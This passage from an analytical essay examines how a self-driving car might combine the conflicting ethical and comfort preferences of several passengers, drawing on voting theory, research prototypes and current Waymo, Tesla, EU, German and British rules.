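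They proved that a rule must respect swap-dominance if it treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Suppose such a rule chose swerving and rejected braking, although braking swap-dominates swerving. Exchanging the two options on just enough ballots gives swerving the lead that braking had. Each change favours swerving, so swerving must still win and braking still lose. But the new ballots are the old ones with the two names exchanged, so a rule that treats options alike must now choose braking and reject swerving, which is a contradiction.

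Under the averaged model, a manoeuvre with a higher weighted sum always swap-dominates one with a lower sum. Plurality rule, the Borda count and many other rules therefore choose the manoeuvre with the highest sum, at least as a joint winner. The car can calculate each manoeuvre's sum and choose the manoeuvre with the highest, without running a vote. Dropping a manoeuvre that did not win then cannot change the winner, which removes the weakness of the Borda count described earlier.

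However, the rules agree only because averaging has already removed the voters' disagreements, so the theorem does not help a designer choose a rule for three real passengers.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the learning step on 20 artificial voters whose true weights they knew. They then held votes among five options, using either the learned models or the true ones. Both methods picked the same winner in 84.3% of cases when each voter had made 30 comparisons, and in 92.4% when each had made 100. The real voters had made only about 14 comparisons each.

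The researchers could test only the averaging for real voters, because nobody knows those voters' true weights. In 3,000 test cases, they compared the averaged model's choice with the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. These figures measure how closely averaging reproduces the result of a vote across all the individual models, but not whether each model describes its voter correctly or whether the decision is morally right.

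This calculation shows how a vote of models can differ from a vote of people. Swerving scores 0.25 higher than staying for Ana and 0.05 higher for Ben, but 0.45 lower for Chloe. The table applies the formula to these differences, then to differences ten times as large. The larger differences represent passengers who answered much more consistently.

| Chance that the model votes to stay | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average | Winner |
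|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original differences | 40% | 48% | 67% | 52% | Stay |
| Differences ten times as large | 1% | 31% | 100% | 44% | Swerve |

The averaged model stays in both cases. The test would count this as a success in the first row, although two of the three passengers want to swerve, and as an error in the second. The match rate therefore depends on how consistent people appear in the models, as well as on how much people agree.

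Noothigattu and colleagues also acknowledged that it is debatable whether a car should consider gender or profession at all, and that the data contain no probabilities or degrees of harm. The system would therefore treat the choice facing Ana, Ben and Chloe as one passenger's life against one pedestrian's, and would not account for the difference between a 55% and a 45% risk.

### Later work on the same approach

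Fourteen answers are too few to estimate 23 weights reliably. Noothigattu and colleagues report that another group improved the predictions by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help to estimate each person's model. A car could use this method for a passenger who has answered only a few questions. But it would estimate an unusual passenger's preferences as closer to average than they are until he or she had answered more.

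Fioravanti and colleagues showed in 2022 that designers can replace swap-dominance with less demanding conditions, such as position-dominance. Braking position-dominates swerving if at least as many voters put it first, at least as many put it in their top two, and so on down the list. This relation cannot form a cycle, and every rule that awards points by position, including plurality and the Borda count, is consistent with it. But removing an option can change the relation between the others. Suppose one passenger ranks the options brake, swerve, stay and another ranks them swerve, stay, brake. Swerving position-dominates braking because they tie on first places and only swerving is in both passengers' top two. If staying becomes impossible, braking and swerving are tied.

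Some of the same researchers also worked with Lee and others on WeBuildAI, a system for distributing donated food. As Noothigattu and colleagues describe it, the Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue must choose which of several hundred organisations, such as food pantries, receives each donation. The voters were a few dozen of the charity's staff, volunteer drivers, donors and recipients. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models of their preferences then predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy.

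This is a closer parallel to a shared car than the Moral Machine is. The voters knew the problem well and had different roles in it, as an owner and her passengers do. The recipients also had a vote, which is like giving one to the cyclist. But a donation can wait a few minutes, and the next donation can make up for a poor decision about the last.

People with such different roles may claim different amounts of influence, but weighting their votes may not provide it in a small group. Suppose Chloe's vote counts for 45%, Ana's for 30% and Ben's for 25%. Any two of them can still outvote the third, so the result is always the same as with equal votes. If Chloe's share rises above 50%, she decides everything. With three voters and two options, apart from ties, weighted voting gives either equal power to all or full control to one person. A designer who wants to give an owner slightly more influence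 has to use a rule that counts scores, or let the owner set limits.

Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020), in *A genetic approach to the ethical knob*, instead had the car learn where to set the knob, aiming for a compromise between passengers' ethical preferences and social values. They used a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate solutions, keeps the best, varies them and repeats. The candidates were neural networks, which learned from simulated collisions.

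Any such algorithm needs a formula for deciding which candidates are best, and that formula alone can determine the ethical decision. If it penalises the squared distance between the knob and each passenger's setting, the best position for Ana, Ben and Chloe is the average, 0.5, and the car stays in its lane. If it penalises the plain distance, the best position is the median, 0.4, and the car swerves. A programmer might choose between these formulas for purely technical reasons.

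### Theories as voters

A single person can also be torn between several moral theories. A common proposal for such cases is to maximise expected choice-worthiness. The person scores each option under each theory, weights the scores by how likely they think each theory is to be true, and picks the option with the highest total. Because the theories may not share a scale, the philosopher William MacAskill suggested carrying out this proposal by treating them as voters and using the Borda count.

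Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tried this on the answers of 51,122 people who had completed all 13 Moral Machine dilemmas. They turned moral theories into six simple principles. Three were utilitarian: save the most lives, including animals; save the most human lives; or save the most years of human life. For the last, they assumed that a child has 75 years left, an adult 50 and an elderly person 25, so one child counts as much as three elderly people. The other three came from deontology. One spares pedestrians at the passengers' expense, another does the same where possible and otherwise avoids swerving, and the third protects people crossing legally.

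Kuilman and colleagues used how often each person's choices fitted a principle to estimate how strongly that person believed in it. They then filled an imaginary parliament of 100 delegates in proportion to these beliefs and compared three voting rules. The first was a majority vote, and the second was a form of Borda count in which delegates could give an option 1, 0 or −1 points, with 0 for cases that their principle did not settle. Under the third, called "my favourite theory", the largest group of delegates always decided.

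Kuilman and colleagues counted how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated. The Borda count seemed to work well on average, but the results varied by about one principle in either direction, and they thought it would be misleading to call any rule significantly better. Their caution seems right, because the measure favours rules that satisfy many principles, whether or not those principles are any good. The beliefs the method assigns to people are also uncertain. For example, Ana spares the cyclist because she puts a low weight on people in the car, but the method could record her as a deontologist.

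A parliament like this can also hide disagreement between passengers. Suppose Ana and Ben each give 55% of their belief to protecting people who cross legally and 45% to saving the most lives, while Chloe gives all of hers to saving the most lives. Saving the most lives averages 63%, so its delegates win every vote in which the two principles conflict, even though two of the three passengers lean the other way.

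### Ruling out what people cannot accept

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, the social choice theorists Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study which options a group should accept at all. In their method, each voter scores the options and marks the acceptable ones. The result is a set of permitted options, which may contain all of them or none.

The method excludes an option if too few voters approve of it, if it harms a minority disproportionately, or if a clearly better option exists, such as one that everybody approves of. To protect minorities, it uses a rule called the disapproval veto core, which lets a group of voters block an option if they all disapprove of it and all rank it low enough. Larger groups can block higher-ranked options. When there are three voters in total, one of them can block an option he or she disapproves of if he or she prefers more than two thirds of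 the full list to it.

If Ana, Ben and Chloe approve of any manoeuvre they score at 0.3 or below, the rules give these results for the four manoeuvres used earlier.

| Manoeuvre | Approved by | Majority approval | Disapproval veto core | All three grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | Ana and Ben | Permitted | Blocked by Chloe | Excluded |
| Brake | Everyone | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
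| Stay | Ben and Chloe | Permitted | Permitted | Excluded, since all approve of braking |
| Half a swerve | Nobody | Excluded | Blocked by Ana or Ben | Excluded |

This looks like a sensible way to find a compromise, and it protects Chloe without letting her choose the manoeuvre. But under the disapproval veto core, she can veto swerving only if half a swerve is on the list. If the planning software leaves it out, Chloe prefers exactly two thirds of the list to swerving, which is not enough for a veto, so swerving is permitted again. If the car can only swerve or stay, neither manoeuvre is excluded on any of the three grounds, and the car needs another rule to choose between them. This is not a flaw in the work, because Dong and colleagues intend the method as a filter before a later decision, but it leaves the hardest case unsolved.

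The approval-weighted version of the veto core gives minorities more power to block an option when fewer people approve of it, and it never permits an option that most voters reject. Dong and colleagues compared the rules on five datasets, including one on who should receive a donated kidney and one from the Moral Machine. In all 60 Moral Machine tests, the ordinary veto core permitted at least one option that fewer than half the voters approved of, while the approval-weighted version never did. In 37 of the 60 kidney tests, simple majority approval permitted an option that a minority should have been able to block.

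The Moral Machine voters in these tests were 137 countries, each with one set of 24 weights. Their options were 100 randomly generated policies, and the researchers used a formula to derive each country's approvals from its weights. Every test contained at least one policy that all 137 countries approved of. Individuals would probably agree much less often, because a country's single set of weights hides the disagreement within it. The results are good evidence of how the rules behave, but not of what passengers would accept. Dong and colleagues also assume that voters are honest, but Chloe could gain by marking manoeuvres as unacceptable when she actually finds them acceptable.

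### Cars that adapt to one passenger

*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that adapts to its passenger by learning how much they care about speed, motion sickness and smooth acceleration. After pairs of simulated trips, it treats the trip with the higher average emotion score as the one the passenger preferred, and adjusts the weights on those three factors accordingly. The weight on avoiding collisions stays fixed.

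The controller was tested on three simulated passengers, each travelling alone. Each was simulated with low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness. Average emotion improved in seven of the nine cases, and there were no collisions. The table shows the weights the controller learned for low susceptibility, and adds what would happen if a car combined them.

| | Speed | Motion sickness | Smooth acceleration |
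|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.865 | 0.098 | 0.037 |
| Bob | 0.135 | 0.806 | 0.059 |
| Zoey | 0.874 | 0.093 | 0.032 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Median of each weight | 0.865 | 0.098 | 0.037 |

The medians equal Alice's weights, so using them would mean Bob's concern about feeling sick had no effect on the ride. Using the averages would give it some effect. Adding up the emotion scores would be a mistake, because they have no common scale. Alice's score is the speed in metres per second, usually between 17 and 20. Zoey's is at most 1 until she feels sick, and then drops to −1,000 or lower.

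Zoey's case also shows a weakness of weighted sums. When she was highly susceptible to motion sickness, one of the four test drives with the learned weights made her noticeably sick for 7.75 seconds, and her average score fell from 0.746 to −33.25. She needs a firm limit on motion sickness, which a higher weight would not guarantee. In a shared car, each passenger could have such a limit, and the passengers could vote on everything else.

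The fixed weight on collisions does not fully separate comfort from safety. With high susceptibility, the car's closest approach to a collision averaged 1.55 seconds when it drove for Alice, who cares only about speed, and 3.81 seconds when it drove for Bob. When passengers vote on speed, they therefore also affect other people's risk, even if they think of speed as a matter of taste.

In *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to infer, from written records of a passenger's speech, mood, posture and circumstances, where the passenger wants to go and which of three driving styles they want (aggressive, standard or conservative). The researchers collected 1,120 trip descriptions from 226 adults and kept 240 for testing. The model chose the right style in 85% of the test cases. If its errors were independent, it would choose the right style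 for each of three passengers only 62% of the time.

In one of their cases, a woman with severe motion sickness is riding with her partner. The system recommends driving cautiously and stopping at a safe place by the road. The record lists the partner only as "social context", with no preferences of their own. If the partner were hurrying to catch a flight, the system would have no second profile to weigh against the woman's. Neither of these prototypes has a procedure for passengers who disagree, and their designers tested them only on stored data or in simulation.

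*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a system designed to capture each individual's preferences accurately. A person gives an opinion on varied examples of a machine's behaviour. A language model then generates possible reasons for those opinions and other reasons to consider, and the person can revise their view. Finally, the person judges the examples for which the system's predictions are least certain. The participants' ideas of good behaviour differed widely, and the system captured them more accurately than simpler methods did. Only nine of the 30 participants judged self-driving cars, so the evidence for this use is thin. But a conversation of this kind could give a voting rule better information than 14 quick choices between imaginary crashes.

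### A million voters or three passengers

A rule that works for a large electorate may work badly for the few passengers in a car. The table compares the two groups, assuming that each person votes independently.

| | 1.3 million voters | Three passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the average setting if one person moves from 0 to 1 | Less than 0.000001 | 0.33 |
| Chance that one person's vote is decisive, if opinion is split 60 to 40 | Practically zero | 48% |
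| Chance that the models pick the losing side, if they misjudge one vote in ten | Practically zero for a 60 to 40 split | 17% for a vote of two to one |

The last row shows that random errors in people's answers don't cancel out among three passengers. Noothigattu and colleagues hoped that much of this noise would cancel out, which it does among a million people. The errors matter most when the passengers disagree. If all three want the same thing, models with 90% accuracy pick the wrong side only 3% of the time. A car should therefore ask its passengers to confirm their settings rather than guess them from a few answers.

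Three passengers are the whole electorate for their car, so counting their preferences involves no sampling error. A survey with a million answers can precisely measure the average opinion of the people who responded, but that average may not suit a particular car. If 60% of the population would swerve and 40% would stay, then 35% of cars with three randomly chosen passengers would have a majority for staying. A national default of swerving would overrule the majority in those cars.

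Ties are a practical problem only for small groups, such as the passengers in a car, where the tie-break may decide who gets hurt. With the same 60 to 40 split, two passengers would disagree 48% of the time, and four would split evenly 35% of the time. Among 1.3 million voters, the chance of an exact tie is only about 1 in 1,400 even if opinion is perfectly balanced, so researchers who test on large electorates can ignore tie-breaking.

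Small groups also have less privacy. Luo and colleagues warn that speech, behaviour and personal details recorded inside a car are sensitive, and a joint setting can reveal more. If the car displays an average of 0.5, Ana and Ben can work out from their own settings that Chloe chose 0.9. If it displays the median, Ana and Chloe can see that Ben chose 0.4. The car could hide the joint setting and keep it in a locked record for investigators, but passengers could still learn something from how the car behaves. If Chloe voted to stay and the car swerves by majority vote, she knows that Ana and Ben both voted to swerve.

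## What cars on the road and the law let passengers decide

Cars that people can ride in today give passengers far fewer choices than the prototypes described above, which try to learn how each passenger wants the car to drive. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, lets riders choose their destination and the cabin temperature. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which a human driver must supervise, lets that driver choose among several driving styles. Neither company lists a personal ethics setting among these controls.

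### Whose choice holds in a shared car

Up to four people can ride in a Waymo, but one of them holds the account and unlocks the doors with the app, according to Waymo's *Hailing your trip*. The booking sets the destination, and Waymo says a trip can include up to four stops. Passengers can apparently change the destination on the way, which may change the price, according to Capital One's *A Guide to Using Waymo Taxis*. Waymo chooses the route. Riders can comment on it afterwards, and Waymo (2021) said its team reviewed all such feedback, but a comment can only affect later trips.

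Comfort settings work differently, because in practice the last passenger to change them on the screen decides. Waymo's *In-car features* lists music, a temperature between 59 and 83 degrees Fahrenheit (15 to 28 Celsius), and a button for calling support. In 2026, Waymo began letting account holders save their preferred temperature, legroom and audio for every future ride. If Ana books the car, it therefore starts with her saved temperature, but Ben or Chloe can change it.

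The most powerful control is the "Pull over" button, in the app and on the passenger screen, which makes the car find a safe place to stop. Since August 2026, passengers in Waymo's Ojai cars have also been able to ask Google's Gemini assistant to pull over, as Android Authority's *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (2026) reports. Any one passenger can therefore end the ride for everybody, which amounts to requiring unanimous consent to continue. This rule suits the decision to stop, because a frightened passenger can get out and the others can book another car. It doesn't help in an emergency, when the car has no time to find a safe place to stop.

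In a Tesla, the person in the driver's seat chooses the driving style and can take the wheel at any time. A passenger in the back can only ask that person to do something different.

| Decision | Waymo taxi | Tesla with Full Self-Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Account holder, at booking | Driver |
| Route | Company | Driver, who can take over |
| Ending the trip early | Anyone with the app or the screen | Driver |
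| Speed and driving style | Company | Driver, from the company's list |
| Weight on harm inside and outside | No setting | No setting |

Two American companies are a small sample, and Chinese services such as Baidu's Apollo Go may give riders different controls. But the pattern plausibly reflects who is responsible for the driving. Tesla can let the driver choose a style because the authorities can hold that driver responsible, whereas Waymo answers for how its driverless cars drive.

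Manufacturers also have reason to avoid discussing ethics. In 2016, a Mercedes-Benz manager reportedly said that the company's self-driving cars would put their passengers' safety first. The company replied that he had been misquoted and that it was not entitled to weigh the value of human life, as Katznelson recounts in *The 21st Century Trolley*.

### A speed profile also divides risk

In October 2025, Tesla added its slowest and fastest driving profiles, "Sloth" and "Mad Max". According to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, Mad Max drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing "Hurry" profile. Electrek reported that within a day, people had seen cars in this mode roll through stop signs and exceed the speed limit by more than 15 miles an hour. These early sightings don't show how often the cars do this.

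Suppose a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead of a car, which starts braking half a second later and slows by 8 metres per second every second. If the car was travelling at 30 miles an hour, it stops just in time. If it was travelling at 45, it hits the pedestrian at about 37. The occupants have seat belts and airbags and will probably be unhurt. Driving at a steady 45 instead of 30 saves the passengers about seven minutes on a ten-mile trip, while the pedestrian bears most of the added risk in this kind of crash.

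A speed profile differs from the setting *w* because driving faster also makes it more dangerous for the occupants to hit a lorry or a wall. But it does change how risk is divided, which a regulator could miss by looking only at the number of crashes. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns that a system could reduce crashes overall while shifting risk from occupants to more vulnerable road users.

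Passengers in a Tesla could easily vote on a driving profile. The profiles run from slow to fast, so if Ana wanted Sloth, Ben wanted Hurry and Chloe wanted Mad Max, the median would be Hurry. However, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, asked Tesla for information about Mad Max and said that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving and for obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). If Ana were driving, Ben and Chloe could outvote her, and she would have to pay any speeding fine that resulted from their choice.

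Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those reports concern the whole system and don't show that the new profile hurt anyone. OECD's *Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max' Mode Promotes Aggressive, Law-Breaking AI Driving* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, classes the mode as a hazard because nobody had reported harm from it.

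Regulators can also take an option away from everyone. In 2022, Tesla recalled more than 50,000 vehicles to disable a feature that let them roll through junctions without fully stopping, according to Insurance Business' *Tesla under scrutiny as it slips out 'Mad Max' driving mode*. Once the feature was disabled, passengers could not have rolling stops even if everyone in the car wanted them.

### German and European limits

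Germany's ethics commission proposed much broader limits in 2017. In the passage Katznelson quotes, it prohibits any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Under this rule, Ana, Ben and Chloe could not have their car spare a child before an adult, even if all three wanted it to. The rule would therefore override the Pareto condition, with good reason, because the people it protects may be outside the car and have no vote.

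The commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. The prohibition is a problem for the knob, which trades one person's risk against another's. A setting of 0.5 may still be acceptable as a way to reduce injuries, but 0.2 and 0.9 are harder to defend.

Finally, people involved in creating "mobility risks" must not sacrifice people who are not. Katznelson finds it unclear who this rule covers, but thinks it may give bystanders priority over passengers. A pedestrian on the pavement seems clearly uninvolved, but a cyclist in the car's lane is harder to classify, since cyclists are also part of traffic.

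These were guidelines. The German act on autonomous driving of 2021 made some of the same ideas binding. As Hölzer summarises it, a car's accident-avoidance system must meet three requirements:

- it is designed to avoid and reduce harm;
- if harm is unavoidable, it takes account of the importance of what is at stake, with human life first;
- if the unavoidable harm is to human life either way, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

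Being inside or outside a car does not seem to be a personal characteristic like age, so the third requirement may not exclude Chloe's 0.9. The first requirement might exclude it, if it means that the car must always choose the option with the least expected harm, but then it would also exclude Ana's 0.2 and Ben's 0.4.

A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles repeats the ban on weighting people by personal characteristics and states directly that the car must not put the protection of people inside it above that of people outside. For the knob, this looks like an upper limit of 0.5 on *w*. As with Eva's limits, the effect on an average depends on how the car applies the limit.

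| How the car applies a limit of 0.5 | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.4: swerve | 0.5: stay |
| To each passenger's setting | 0.4: swerve | 0.37: swerve |
| Only to the joint setting | 0.4: swerve | 0.5: stay |

If the car limits each passenger's setting before averaging them, a rule meant to protect people outside the car makes an injury more likely overall, because swerving carries the higher risk. However, the regulation also requires the car to minimise risks to occupants and other road users. If that means the lowest total risk, the car must stay in its lane and the passengers have nothing to vote on. The regulation does not specify how to add the two groups' risks together.

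The regulation guarantees passengers one control, a way to ask the car to stop. A March 2026 amendment added provisions for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

### How the law changes a vote

The law can rule out an option before passengers vote on it. One example is a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which covers systems that may still ask a human to take over. As Hölzer describes it, the car may swerve to avoid a collision only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for occupants and other road users, does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

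In the version of the example where the car can also brake, swerving is far more dangerous for an occupant than braking, so it fails the first condition, which rules out Ana's first choice. Ana and Ben both prefer braking to staying, so the car brakes, as it would have under the median without the regulation.

Hölzer would go further and make braking the default response in all crash scenarios. He argues that a car cannot predict well enough what will happen if it leaves its lane, because other road users may react unexpectedly and the surface may be worse. He also points out that current systems cannot reliably recognise age or gender, or always count the people in front of them. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate. His proposal would leave passengers almost no emergency decisions, but they could still disagree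 about speed and passing distance, which affect how often the car has to brake hard.

Removing options can make a vote easier to settle. In the earlier majority cycle, manoeuvre Y involved a severe breach of traffic rules, X a lesser one and Z none. If the law excludes Y, the cycle disappears and Z wins, because Ana and Ben both prefer Z to X.

Under other rules, the order of steps in the software can change the result. Where the law bans mounting the pavement, a car that adds up rescaled scores swerves if its software removes that option before rescaling, but stays in its lane if the software rescales first. A programmer can therefore determine what happens to the cyclist, perhaps by accident, even when the law on mounting the pavement is clear.

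### Who is responsible in Britain

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns responsibility mainly to companies. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. If nobody on board needs to be ready to take control, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. Part 2 of the act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, makes it a crime to use a driverless vehicle without such oversight, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

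Some cars will still have a "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to take control but is not driving. If Ana sits in the driver's seat, she has this role, and Ben and Chloe have no equivalent. She is generally not guilty of an offence for how the car drives itself. She can lose this protection if she does not take over within the time allowed after the car asks her to, or if she deliberately interferes with its equipment so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to.

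Choosing an approved ethics setting is not among the exceptions, so if such a setting existed, Ana would seem to keep her protection after choosing 0.2. This would weaken Lin's objection that users could face blame for premeditated injuries, at least for British driving offences. But the company would then be responsible for Ana's choice, which gives it a strong reason to offer a narrow range or no setting at all. Compensation falls under an earlier act, which has made insurers directly liable to victims since April 2021, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

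Passengers who loaded their own voting program into a hired car to get around the company could be breaking the law, because the act extends the existing offence of tampering with a vehicle to software that controls its motion.

The standard that companies must meet is not yet final. In June 2026, the British government published ten draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The first requires compliance with traffic law, which would rule out a profile that drives 15 miles an hour over the speed limit. Under the sixth, the car should minimise risk to occupants and other road users without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. Because the occupants are also a group, this might exclude very low settings as well as very high ones. The company is responsible for complying. The government expects the full framework to be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's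 *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

The act gives people outside the car some influence. Before issuing the principles, the minister must consult organisations that represent road users, road safety and the industry, so a cyclists' group can argue about the limits that apply to every car.

International rules also make manufacturers responsible for showing that their systems are safe. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, with support from China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, among others. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human. A manufacturer that offered a choice of settings would probably have to show this for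 each one. With five speed profiles and five ethics settings, there would be 25 combinations to test.

### Common practice and fair practice

The lack of ethics settings does not show that passengers should have no say. Companies may omit them because they fear lawsuits, because sensors cannot supply the necessary information, or because few customers ask for them. Riders who accept the standard service have not necessarily approved of how it divides risk, and most have probably never heard how.

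Legal rules are better evidence of what a society accepts, since governments consult the public and have to defend their decisions. But a rule can also reflect what inspectors can test or what manufacturers lobbied for. The EU's apparent limit of 0.5 on the weight for people inside the car doesn't show whether Ana and Ben may expose Chloe to more danger to protect a cyclist.

Waymo could use its own records to learn how often passengers disagree about comfort or about continuing a trip, for example by counting how often someone changes the temperature the account holder set or stops a shared ride early. Those counts would not show whether the car had passed a cyclist too closely, because cyclists cannot use the car's screen to object.
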